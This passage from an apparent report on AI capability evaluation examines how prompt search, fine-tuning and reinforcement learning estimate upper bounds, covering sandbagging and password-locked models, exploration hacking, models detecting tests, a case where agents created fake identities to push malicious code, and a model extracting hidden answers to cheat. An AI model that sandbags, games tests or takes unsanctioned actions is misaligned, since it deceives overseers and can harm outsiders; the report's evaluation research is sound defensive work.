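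The best protection against an inflated score is a scoring method that the search never used. Lumer and colleagues had a model from a different company regrade the results of 12 tasks. The gain was 0.129 under the new grader, compared with 0.069 under the original graders, so it was not just an artifact of the original graders. Human experts can also regrade a small sample. At half an hour per output, comparing 50 outputs from the starting prompt with 50 from the final one would take 50 hours of expert time, whereas grading every rollout in a 3,000-rollout search would take 1,500 hours.

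More informative grading may also reduce inflation. When Lumer and colleagues gave GEPA only a total score, without saying which part of the answer had failed, the validation score rose by 0.040 and the held-out score fell by 0.021. They ran only two searches with each type of feedback, so the result is tentative.

### Teaching instead of eliciting

A prompt can also raise the score by supplying knowledge that the model lacks. "Identify the type of database before attacking it" is general advice, and the model still has to work out the attack. But if the prompt contains the finished attack, the score reflects the prompt writer's ability rather than the model's.

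Ding and colleagues found an extreme example in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent does chores such as heating food. Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote the scaffold for a model with only 0.8 billion parameters, and success on the practice tasks rose from 0% to 100%. But the new scaffold was a 503-line program that never called the small model. Opus had written the solutions into it as fixed rules, which also worked almost perfectly on held-out tasks.

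To find out where such gains come from, Ding and colleagues divide each one into three parts:

total gain = overfitting + extra compute + remainder.

They estimate overfitting by removing the shortcuts they find and measuring how far the score falls. They estimate the effect of extra compute by giving the original scaffold as much compute as the new one uses. Across 21 combinations of model, benchmark and optimizer with significant gains, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain on average and extra compute for 14%. The remainder is an upper limit on real improvement, because they can miss shortcuts.

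Results varied widely by benchmark. On software tasks, the remainder made up more than half the gain in all five combinations, but two of those scaffolds scored below the original on held-out tasks.

An evaluator can reduce the risk of teaching by having the model under evaluation write its own prompts, though a model may do this poorly, as gpt-5-mini did in the ReCreate experiments. The evaluator can also check for teaching by giving the optimized prompt to a much weaker model. If the weaker model improves just as much, the prompt probably supplies most of the solution.

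Outside knowledge is legitimate if the attacker would have it too. A state program can employ virologists, and an amateur can ask a stronger public model to write prompts. For a state program, the evaluator could test an expert working with the model, then subtract what the expert achieves without it. For an amateur, the prompt should contain only what an amateur could find or generate.

### When a prompt fitted to one target gives the right score

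All these corrections assume that the prompt has to work on new tasks. But some attackers care about only one target, and if they can retry it and tell when they have succeeded, they can benefit from a prompt that works only on that target. This describes the retryable targets in the Princeton study, where the most successful strategy was to rewrite the prompt for each puzzle. Discarding that result as overfitting would understate the threat.

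In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) show how different the two measurements can be. They searched for one reusable scaffold on 45 command-line tasks, selected it on another 10 and tested it on 34 more. Across three models, the average score was 63.2% both before and after the search.

The agent solved 85.6% of the full set of 89 tasks when it could instead revise its scaffold for each task, with five attempts and a test to check each attempt. It solved 82.0% with plain repeated attempts, and an agent that kept its scaffold but learned from its previous attempt solved 87.1%. Most of the advantage therefore came from retries and a reliable check, both of which the attacker also has.

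Fitting the scaffold helped much more on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that give frequent feedback. Wang and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite its own memory, skills and tools while it played each game. It averaged 77.5, compared with 43.3 with a fixed scaffold and the same number of actions. A difficult security target that responds to every command may be more like these games than like the command-line tasks.

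There may also be little to overfit when there is only one target. In *Where Autonomy Belongs*, access to the scoring code changed the score by less than 1% on a circle-packing problem, because the score measured exactly the arrangement the agents were meant to improve.

A score from an optimized prompt is valid only if the prompt search uses no more than the attacker would have. For example, an attacker with a copy of a server program can see whether an exploit works but can't read the evaluator's solution. The evaluator must also count every attempt, including those made only to improve the prompt.

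The inflated 46% from the first example is wrong even for an attacker who can retry. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of success, an attacker who makes ten attempts at the same target has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 30% for an attacker who gets only one attempt.

| Threat | Suitable score |
|---|---|
| One target that the attacker can copy, retry and check | Share of targets beaten at least once within the attacker's budget, with prompts fitted to each target |
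| One live target that allows a single attempt, with a replica for practice | First-attempt success on an altered version of the replica, with a prompt fitted to the original replica |
| Many different targets attacked with one prompt | Success rate on held-out tasks from different sources |
| A user who cannot tell good answers from bad ones | Quality of a single answer on held-out tasks, as judged by graders the search did not use |

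## Can prompt search reveal what fine-tuning would, or what a model is hiding?

Prompt search doesn't change a model's weights, and it works only if it can find a prompt that gets the model to do its best. An attacker with a copy of the weights can train the model further, and a sandbagging model may fail on every prompt the evaluator is likely to try.

A model might succeed only when its prompt contains a password of six random letters. There are about 309 million possible passwords, so a search that makes 3,000 different guesses has roughly a one-in-100,000 chance of finding it. An optimizer does no better than blind guessing, because a prompt with five correct letters scores the same as a prompt with none. The 3/n limit would still hold for prompts drawn at random. But if the password is some feature of real use, every prompt outside the test contains it, and failures inside the test provide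 no evidence about those prompts.

### Models with a locked skill

Researchers build models like this to test elicitation methods, because they know in advance what the model can do. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models of about 7 billion parameters to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden skill without the password.

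Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked solutions called demonstrations, needed very little data. On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because the model learns less from a one-letter answer than from a full solution. Demonstrations from one subject usually unlocked the others too, even when each subject had its own password.

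The quality of the demonstrations limited how much performance the locked models recovered. When the demonstrations came from a weak model, Llama 7B, the locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often scored far below their results with the password.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which needs a verifier but no demonstrations. In one version, the model wrote 640 solutions in each of 50 rounds and trained on the best 64. This recovered most of the programming skill. It did much worse in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a very weak model and so rarely produced a correct solution to learn from.

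The study does not show that prompting would have failed, because Greenblatt and colleagues did not try to protect the models against clever prompts and consider these models a poor test of prompting. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared prompts containing solved examples with fine-tuning on password-locked models. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning was generally more effective.

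### Five models and two teams

AISI worked with Anthropic and the research organization FAR.AI on a harder test of prompting. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a contest between two teams of three or four people. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which ones were underperforming.

Two of the five models were sandbaggers, both built from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Cedar imitated an 8-billion-parameter model on many kinds of task unless its prompt began with an unusual string of tokens. Oak underperformed only on capture-the-flag puzzles, and did well even on those if its tool descriptions were indented by two spaces instead of the usual four. The other three models did not sandbag, but the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to attract suspicion.

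The blue team first had 160 person-hours for prompting, reading transcripts and examining activations. It tried solved examples and 16 other system prompts, including Bible verses. It classified one of the five models correctly, suspected all three honest models, and concluded that Cedar was the only one fit to deploy. Prompting had raised Cedar's scores less than it raised the scores of the small model Cedar was imitating.

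Prompting worked better on Oak. It raised the score on the security puzzles by 8 points, while the password raised it by 13, and the team correctly flagged Oak. But 8 points is about six of the 78 puzzles, and prompts produced gains of that size in honest models too.

The blue team then received another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. It fine-tuned each copy on one transcript of a stronger model solving a task from the test. This restored all of Cedar's hidden performance. The team ran out of time to do the same for Oak on the security puzzles. It trained Oak on other tasks instead, saw no improvement on the puzzles and wrongly cleared the model. The final score was two out of five.

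After the game, the researchers found that training on one transcript from the security puzzles raised Oak's score by about 35 points. The password unlocks only 13 points, so the training must also have improved the model in other ways. Honest models gained too, in one case by 10 points on GPQA. These extra gains make it hard to prove that a model is sandbagging, but they are less of a problem for an evaluator who wants an upper bound and can use the higher score. Taylor and colleagues likewise suggest that developers prioritize removing underperformance over detecting it.

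The blue team also trained the models not to refuse requests, which recovered none of the hidden performance. A helpful-only model no longer refuses openly, but it could still do a task badly on purpose. Developers rely on such models in many capability tests. Anthropic, for example, reported in 2026 that a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 remained well below the capability needed to run an influence operation autonomously.

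### When fine-tuning removes underperformance

Redwood Research argues that helpful-only training removes only some kinds of underperformance. If a model dislikes harmful tasks in general, the training will probably remove the aversion, because it will include some of those tasks. A model that sandbags only on a few important tests may never sandbag during training, so the developer has to fine-tune on the dangerous task itself and argue that the model would underperform on those training tasks too.

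That argument can fail, as it did with Oak, whose behavior on the security puzzles did not change after training on other tasks. Redwood gives a similar example, in which a developer has ten dangerous tasks and uses five for training and five for testing. If the model sandbags on only one task, and that task is in the test set, the developer never trains against the sandbagging.

Even with the right tasks, training a model on demonstrations is only guaranteed to bring its performance up to a certain level. Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* puts that level at the skill shown in the demonstrations or the model's ability to imitate them, whichever is lower. Suppose a developer trains a model on grandmasters' chess moves. If the model still plays below grandmaster level, it probably can't play any better, but if it now plays like a grandmaster, it may still be hiding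 superhuman play.

The guarantee is weaker for hacking than for chess because a model may fail when it copies a human expert's approach but succeed with its own. Redwood notes that on one set of research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as people did.

When nobody can supply good demonstrations, the developer has to use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own best attempts. A sandbagging model can defeat this by never making a good attempt, which is called exploration hacking. In Redwood's example, a model knows of an unpublished flaw in Linux but never mentions it during training, so there is nothing to reward. GEPA has the same weakness because it makes no progress when every attempt fails.

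Jang and colleagues built models that resist reinforcement learning by training versions of Qwen3-14B to underperform on multiple-choice biosecurity questions. One version was trained to pick wrong answers, and reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 25% (chance) to more than 50%. Another always picked the shortest answer, and its accuracy did not change. Because it gave the same answer on every attempt, there was no better attempt to reinforce.

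A third model wrote subtly faulty code whenever a program imported Inspect, the software that AISI uses for evaluations. Its code passed about 20% of the checks in that case and 65% otherwise. Reinforcement learning barely reduced this behavior when the researchers had instilled it thoroughly, but about 100 steps of supervised fine-tuning on good solutions from a smaller model removed it completely.

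Redwood Research's *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking (aka sandbagging)* proposes training on human examples first, or letting several different models attempt each task and training all of them on the best attempt. One accidental success might make a model sandbag less on other tasks, leading to more successes and more training against sandbagging. The evidence for such a cascade is tentative. In Redwood's own experiments, reinforcement learning on locked models was reasonably efficient, but slower than one would expect from a rapid cascade.

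*Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (2026) found that even poor demonstrations help if reinforcement learning follows. The researchers trained gpt-oss-120b to sandbag, then tried to recover its ability using weaker models as supervisors. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb* gives the figures. Demonstrations from the weakest supervisor recovered 40% of the model's mathematical ability, and adding reinforcement learning raised this to 88%. Reinforcement learning alone almost always failed. Supervised fine-tuning on just ten verified examples recovered between 83% and 99%.

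These results depended on the model being unable to tell training from deployment. When it could, the 88% fell to 36%, because the model answered well in training and sandbagged again afterward. That is a serious problem for a company that wants useful work from the model. It may matter less in a dangerous-capability evaluation, since good answers on fresh tasks during training already reveal the skill. The evaluator has to record those answers as well as the score after training. Recording them doesn't help if the model also holds back during training, and Jang and colleagues built models that did.

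### What training buys an attacker

An attacker with the weights does not care whether training uncovers an old skill or teaches a new one. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), which reports the OpenAI fine-tuning of gpt-oss mentioned earlier, tested this case. It assumed a skilled attacker with a seven-figure computing budget, at least the whole budget of a major criminal group on RAND's scale. The team used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods on the larger of the two gpt-oss models.

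Training made a large difference in biology. On one set of long-form questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the trained version passed the human expert baseline. Some of the improvement came from removing refusals and some from training that added biological skill, including practice with a web browser. The trained model still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

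In cybersecurity, training achieved little. Wallace and colleagues trained on 264 capture-the-flag puzzles, but the score on a separate professional-level set rose only slightly, within the margin of error. On five simulated networks, every version of the model failed every time unless it received hints. They also tried imitating a stronger model's successes and choosing the best of several possible next actions, but neither method added more than four points.

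The model's failures were mostly general ones, such as wasting time on slow commands, misunderstanding the limits of its tools and abandoning promising approaches too early. Better scaffolds can sometimes correct such faults, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their scaffolds were simple. A large training budget therefore does not replace a search over prompts and scaffolds. In the Princeton study, prompt refinement beat self-training with the same amount of compute.

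Repeated attempts looked more promising. Wallace and colleagues estimated that 367 attempts per puzzle would bring the success rate on the professional set to 75%. A short attempt with DeepSeek v4 Flash cost $0.42, so that many would cost about $150 per puzzle. This approach only works on targets that an attacker can retry hundreds of times.

The studies' sample sizes allow a rough estimate of how the costs of prompting and training compare, although the studies do not compare them directly. The table assumes $10 per rollout. For the demonstration, it assumes an expert who charges $150 an hour and needs 20 hours, which is how long AISI estimates a human expert would take to complete The Last Ones.

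| Method | Amount of data | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | One expert demonstration | $3,000, plus training |
| Prompt search | 3,000 rollouts | $30,000 |
| Reinforcement learning | 24,000 rollouts, as in the GEPA comparison | $240,000, plus training |
| Worst-case training by a skilled attacker | Not stated | $1 million or more, as Wallace and colleagues assume |

On these figures, a demonstration is the cheapest check, and some evaluators may be spending money on prompts that they should spend on an expert. But one demonstration may not be enough. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag without being deliberately trained to. In a small experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, models that had the lock from the start of their training took two to four times as much data to unlock as models that acquired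 it later.

### Do current models hold back?

Researchers deliberately trained all of these sandbaggers, and there is less evidence about ordinary models. Apollo Research reported in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* in 2025 that GPT-5 sometimes underperformed in tests to avoid losing capabilities it needed for a long-term goal. The goals testers put in the system prompt strongly affected how deceptive the model was, so the result is better evidence of what GPT-5 could do under pressure than of what it did by default.

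Jang and colleagues asked whether frontier models would think of exploration hacking on their own. Some models reasoned explicitly about holding back once they had enough information about their training, and they did so more often when they found that information in their environment than when the prompt supplied it. The models were more able to work out such a strategy than inclined to carry it out.

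Models can increasingly tell when they are being tested. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguish evaluations from real use, and that the model mentions being tested much more often than earlier models did. So far, this has had only modest effects on its behavior. In September, OpenAI cautioned in the alignment section of Astra's system card that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable, partly because of findings about its awareness of being evaluated.

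This evidence weakens an earlier Redwood argument that prompting a helpful-only version of a model would be enough because models were not yet capable of targeted sandbagging. Models can now recognize tests and plan to underperform on them. Trusting a prompted score therefore has to depend more on models not being inclined to sandbag, which is harder to verify than a lack of ability.

A score can also be too low because the evaluator tested the wrong model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how Anthropic's apps passed flagged prompts from Claude Fable 5 to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log, not in the answer. An optimizer that ignored the log would have tuned some prompts on Opus 4.8. Evaluators could solve this problem with access to the model without its safeguards, but not with a larger search budget.

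### Where prompt search is enough

Prompt search alone can support an upper bound when the attackers are outsiders using a hosted model whose developer doesn't sell fine-tuning, because they can change the prompt and the scaffold but not the weights. An evaluator who searches more thoroughly than they could has covered the same options. The bound still assumes that the model isn't sandbagging, which the evaluator can check by fine-tuning a copy on a few demonstrations from the same kinds of task as the test. If the score barely moves, sandbagging up to the level of the demonstrations is unlikely. If it jumps, the model may have learned something new from the training, but the evaluator still can't safely use the prompted score as a bound.

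For open or stolen weights, the evaluator has to train the model and then search for prompts and scaffolds for the trained version, because attackers can combine the two and pool their results for years. Even the study by Wallace and colleagues did not establish an upper limit on capability. Its training data was limited, and its conclusions were comparative. The trained model fell short of o3 and added little to what other open models could already do.

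If a model may be concealing its ability, evaluators need demonstrations of the dangerous task itself, whether or not anyone outside the company can access the weights. Demonstrations work up to the level of the best available demonstrator, so nobody can write them for attacks that no human expert would think of. Reinforcement learning is the main alternative for those attacks, but it can fail if the model consistently avoids its best strategies.

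## How much do evaluators spend now, and what do the rules require?

Recent evaluation reports usually give the number of attempts and the token limit, but few give the number of prompts the evaluators tried. In July 2026, AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In ten attempts at The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network, Kimi K3 completed the attack once and reached step 17 of 32 on average. The assessment does not describe the prompts or mention any effort to improve them.

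Ten attempts can easily miss a capability that a model shows only rarely. If Kimi K3's true success rate were 10%, all ten attempts would fail about 35% of the time. A missed success would have mattered because Moonshot planned to publish the weights four days after the assessment appeared.

### What evaluators disclose

The computing for such tests is cheap compared with a prompt search. The Decoder reports that one 100-million-token attempt at an AISI network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Ten attempts with Opus would cost about $850, and a search of 3,000 such attempts about $255,000. The same search with DeepSeek would cost under $4,000.

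Harder networks cost more to break into. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the median cost of breaking into Zero Energy as $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At those prices, the successful runs cost roughly $2,000 in total for the newer model and $4,700 for the older one. A 3,000-rollout search at $168 each would cost about $500,000, or half the budget of a major criminal group on RAND's scale.

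Both Astra models succeeded without a better prompt. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but according to Thesis9, AISI cautioned that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

METR (2026) used a ReAct scaffold to test GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks before the model's release. OpenAI supplied a "railfree" version of the model, access to its raw reasoning, and instructions for setting up the Codex scaffold. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published summary. Such agreements can limit what outside evaluators disclose about their methods.

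The table lists what evaluators have disclosed about some recent tests. "Not stated" means that the published account leaves the item out.

| Test | Date | Attempts, limits or running time | Prompts and scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI and CAISI: Kimi K3 on The Last Ones | July 2026 | 10 attempts, 100M tokens each | Not stated |
| AISI: short cybersecurity tasks | May 2026 | 2.5M tokens per task; number of attempts not stated | A simple scaffold; prompt tuning not stated |
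| AISI: open and closed models on simulated networks | July 2026 | 100M tokens per attempt | No tuning for the open models |
| AISI: GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy | November 2026 | 12 attempts, median 15.4 hours per success | Safeguards and internet access off |
| METR: GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks | June 2026 | METR's time-horizon tasks | ReAct scaffold |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra against a browser | Summer 2026 | 41 hours in total, up to 64 subagents | High reasoning setting and web access, no hints |

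Neither the Kimi K3 assessment nor AISI's account of the short tasks reports staff time or mentions an automated prompt optimizer. The steps Anthropic took with Mythos 5.1, described earlier, deal with refusals but do not by themselves improve the prompts.

AISI automates prompt search when it tests safeguards. In February 2026, it introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique for finding jailbreaks that work on many requests. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts asking a chatbot for help with anthrax and turning to a custom algorithm when it refused. Lack of expertise is therefore unlikely to be the main reason capability tests don't include similar searches.

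Evaluators sometimes limit effort on purpose. AISI caps its short tasks at 2.5 million tokens to compare models released at different times, and acknowledges that the cap and the simple scaffold understate what models can do. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt with the cap, and all six on every attempt without it. A fixed setup is useful for tracking progress, but its scores are a poor basis for an upper bound on capability.

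### METR's method for adjusting a score

Evaluators can also account for better elicitation without doing all of it. METR (2024) published guidelines for estimating what a model could do after a moderate amount of further elicitation work. The method has three main steps.

The evaluator begins with basic elicitation, which includes fine-tuning the model to follow instructions and use tools, and giving it the best available scaffold. The agent should at least be able to reason step by step, run commands and manage tasks too long for its memory. If several versions of the model or scaffold exist, the evaluator uses the one that performs best.

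Next, the evaluator runs the agent on practice tasks, reads the failures and sorts them into three groups:

- **Spurious failures** have an easy fix that would work on almost any task. Examples are refusals, a bug that cuts off the instructions, and an agent that submits its answer unchecked with most of its tokens unspent.
- **Real failures** have no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept.
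- **Tradeoffs** have an easy fix for one kind of task that may cause trouble on another. An agent that checks every step may run out of tokens, but one that checks less may make more mistakes.

The evaluator fixes all the spurious failures and tries to reduce the others. Under METR's stopping rule, this work can stop once the evaluator has dealt with every major type of failure, or with the five most important types if new ones keep appearing. The rule does not depend on the number of prompts or rollouts.

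Finally, the evaluator runs the agent on held-out tasks and adjusts the score. For each spurious failure, the evaluator can fix the problem and rerun the task, correct the mistake and let the agent continue, or count the attempt as a success. Real failures still count as failures, and tradeoffs can too if the evaluator made a reasonable effort to fix them on the practice tasks.

Suppose an agent solves 10 of 40 held-out tasks. Of the 30 failures, 6 are spurious, 9 are tradeoffs and 15 are real. The unadjusted score is 25%. Counting the spurious failures as successes raises it to 40%, and counting the tradeoffs as well raises it to 62.5%. The adjustment needs no new rollouts, but the result depends heavily on how the evaluator classifies each failure.

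METR offers some tests for that judgment. If a failure is spurious and comes from the model's habits, an attentive person with no expertise in the subject should be able to spot and correct it. The model should also err in the same direction each time. Always assuming that a task is easier than it is, for example, is a correctable habit, but a model that errs in both directions may be bad at judging difficulty.

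A failure caused by missing knowledge counts as spurious if one piece of text, added to every prompt, would supply that knowledge, and as real if each task needs its own hint. This rule helps keep evaluators from teaching the model the answers. But it can understate the threat to a target that an attacker can try repeatedly, because the attacker can write a prompt for that target alone.

The guidelines also include checks on the evaluator. An outside reviewer can read the transcripts to confirm that the evaluator classified each remaining failure correctly. Low scores on easy tasks suggest poor elicitation, and much higher scores on the practice tasks than on the held-out tasks suggest overfitting. The evaluator should test the whole procedure on a model whose abilities are known, and could also test it on a password-locked model.

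At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically, that they do not expect another team to do much better, and that any safety margin they used is large enough. This declaration is only their opinion of their own work until another team tries to beat the score, which METR recommends as a later step.

When METR published the guidelines, it had not run a full evaluation with them or tested whether the three groups behave as expected, and it called its recommendations informed guesses. METR warns that the adjusted score may be too high if the evaluator wrongly treats real failures as spurious, or too low if some fixable weakness never appears as a distinct mistake.

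The main cost is labor. METR hoped that a small, experienced team could complete the process within a month. Four people working full time for a month would put in about 640 hours, which would cost about $96,000 at the $150 an hour assumed earlier for an expert. Three 3,000-rollout searches at $10 per rollout would cost slightly less, at $90,000.

Longer attempts have made transcripts much harder to read since 2024. An agent's token count usually includes text that the model rereads at each step, but even if only 1% of a 100-million-token attempt were new text, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours to read that 1%. AISI has released Transect, a tool to help evaluators decide which parts of a transcript to examine closely.

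### AISI's protocol for elicitation experiments

METR's guidelines lead to an adjusted score for one model, while the protocol that the AI Security Institute published in July 2025 is meant to make elicitation experiments reliable and comparable across research teams.

Before the main experiment, researchers choose a baseline, decide how to analyze the results, and run a pilot study. They also guard against data leakage, in which information from the test tasks influences the setup, and allow for differences between practice and test tasks. These precautions help them tell whether a new prompt or scaffold improves performance.

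Under the protocol, researchers also look for egregious failures and fix them, check that the agent is using its tools properly, and exhaust the prompt techniques that could help, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning. The published summary does not define when these techniques are exhausted or set a minimum number of prompts or rollouts. AISI treats the more creative parts of the work as evolving norms and has a working group to coordinate them.

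Researchers record negative results as well as positive ones. AISI says this is to avoid duplicated work, but the record would also help an outsider judge how strong an upper bound is. A report that includes only the winning prompt leaves out how many others failed and how the evaluator chose them.

AISI has since released a tool called optstop, which keeps testing where results are uncertain and stops where estimates are precise or stable enough. This can free part of the budget, but it doesn't determine how many prompts to try, because a precise estimate of one prompt's score can still be far below what a better prompt would achieve.

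### What the rules say about effort

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary code that companies can sign and use to demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories agree to minimize the risk of "under-elicitation" by using state-of-the-art techniques, including prompt engineering, scaffolds, fine-tuning and changes to how much computing the model uses. For misuse risks, their elicitation must at least match what relevant attackers could realistically carry out.

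This is close to what an upper bound requires, but it lets the company decide which attackers are relevant. Two companies could follow the same rule and set budgets that differ by a factor of 100 if one planned for RAND's individual professional hacker and the other for a major criminal group.

The code also calls for adequate staff, computing and time. The only number it gives is an example of at least 20 business days for most risks and evaluation methods. This covers the whole evaluation, including designing the tests and analyzing the results, and the code does not specify how much of it should go to prompt search.

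Large developers' own frameworks contain similar language. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, evaluations should approximate the full capability that the attacker in the company's threat model could extract. OpenAI commits to using its strongest settings, a version of the model that rarely refuses, and the best available scaffolds. It treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

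The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, since rewritten, likewise required testers to consider what a realistic attacker could gain from scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompting. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets a looser aim of giving the model suitable scaffolds and other additions, so that the company's tests cover the systems people are likely to build with it.

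Some early frameworks set numerical thresholds for how often to test. The 2024 version of Anthropic's policy called for a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed for one after each sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Neither these versions nor the EU code sets a minimum number of prompts, rollouts or dollars for the search.

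The White House finalized a framework in August 2026 for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). Participation is voluntary, so the framework can't require any particular effort from developers.

### Too little time for a sequential search

Outside evaluators often have little time with a model before its release. Constantin reports that AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, at most 96 hours. OpenAI published the model's system card on November 17.

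AISI could fit in 12 long attempts by running them in parallel, but a successful GEPA iteration has three stages that must run in sequence: testing the parent prompt, testing the revised prompt, and validation. Each stage takes a median of 15.4 hours, so six fit in 96 hours. One is needed to score the starting prompt, which leaves time for about two iterations.

The EU code's example of 20 business days would be better but still too short for the full search of 80 iterations. Four weeks of continuous running would allow about 43 stages, enough for about 18 iterations if 30% of revised prompts reach validation, as in the earlier example. An evaluator with so little time would do better to test many prompts in parallel.

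Tests that begin after release can be just as hurried. AISI and CAISI published their Kimi K3 results seven days after the model came out. They ran only some of their cybersecurity tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they based their estimate of its overall cyber capability on one benchmark of 41 tasks.

A developer may also improve a model after outsiders have tested it. After AISI published results for Claude Mythos Preview, it received a newer version, which was the first model to complete a network called Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. An upper bound for one version may therefore be too low for the next, even if the evaluator's search was thorough.

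Evaluators also have to choose which models to test. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that METR may delay some measurements or skip a model because its capacity is limited.

### Containing agents during a search

More attempts also give a capable agent more opportunities to cause harm. In July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times on seven models, with internet access and without the developers' misuse filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions AISI cataloged, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

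In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

At the same rate, a search of 3,000 rollouts would include about 246 runs with unsanctioned actions. This is a rough illustration, because most of the actions belonged to one connected line of activity and some agents reused accounts that other agents had left behind. Still, an evaluator who plans thousands of rollouts has to be able to contain behavior that might never appear in ten rollouts.

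In some runs, a mistake in the task prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge within the intended limits. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks may push models toward rule-breaking solutions, although some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. An optimizer tries many prompts that nobody has checked, and some could contain similar mistakes.

A search can also favor prompts that encourage cheating. METR believes that the prompts in a scaffold can affect how often models cheat. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's ability depended heavily on how it treated the cheating attempts.

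AISI disclosed the incident in August and paused its highest-risk cybersecurity tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on October 1 that AISI could resume most evaluation activity, having tightened its controls on internet access, introduced monitoring during the tests and reassessed their design. Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic went further and cut internet access for all its evaluations until it could guarantee control of its agents.

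These precautions make the tests less like real attacks. AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would, but kept it off throughout the Zero Energy tests. The Astra models succeeded anyway, so the restriction doesn't weaken the evidence that they can break into such a network. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are harder to interpret, because an attacker could let the model look up documentation or download a tool it lacked.

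Evaluators can recover some of that realism by putting tools and reference material on an isolated network, but they have to guess what an attacker's agent would look for. An approach found by the prompt search will fail in the test if it needs a missing tool, even though it might work for an attacker.

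## How should an evaluator set the budget?

No existing rule sets a minimum for prompt optimization, so each evaluator has to decide when to stop. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's approach, which aims to measure the score a model could reach with about as much extra work as a motivated bad actor would do. But someone can always find a further improvement, and the paper leaves open how much effort is appropriate.

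### Match the attacker's effort

One rule is to search as hard as the attacker would. If the threat is a criminal group with $500,000 to spend on optimization, the evaluator needs to know what the model can do after a $500,000 search. Some developers' frameworks already call for this, as described earlier. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommends that one of these developers give more detail about the resources it assumes attackers have.

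*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University (Zhang, 2026), proposes that before testing, the evaluator describe the attacker by six attributes, including money, technical skill and time, and register the description publicly. The first four financial levels have upper limits of $1,000, $50,000, $1 million and $10 million, and the fifth has no limit. Of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all cost less than $50,000. The attacker's skill determines which methods the evaluator tests. These might be only simple jailbreaks for a beginner, but could include fine-tuning and systematic prompt optimization for an expert.

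Time can limit an attacker more than money does. One of Zhang's examples is a criminal group of five with $50,000 to $1 million and at most a week. At $10 per rollout, the group could afford a 3,000-rollout search, but on long tasks it would not have time to run the rollouts one after another. It would have to test prompts in parallel, so an evaluator matching this group would do the same.

Matching has a weakness even when the evaluator knows the attacker's budget exactly, because two equally good searches can have different luck. Suppose any search of this size has a chance q of finding a prompt that lifts the model over the threshold. The chance that the evaluator misses it and one equally matched attacker finds it is

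q(1 − q),

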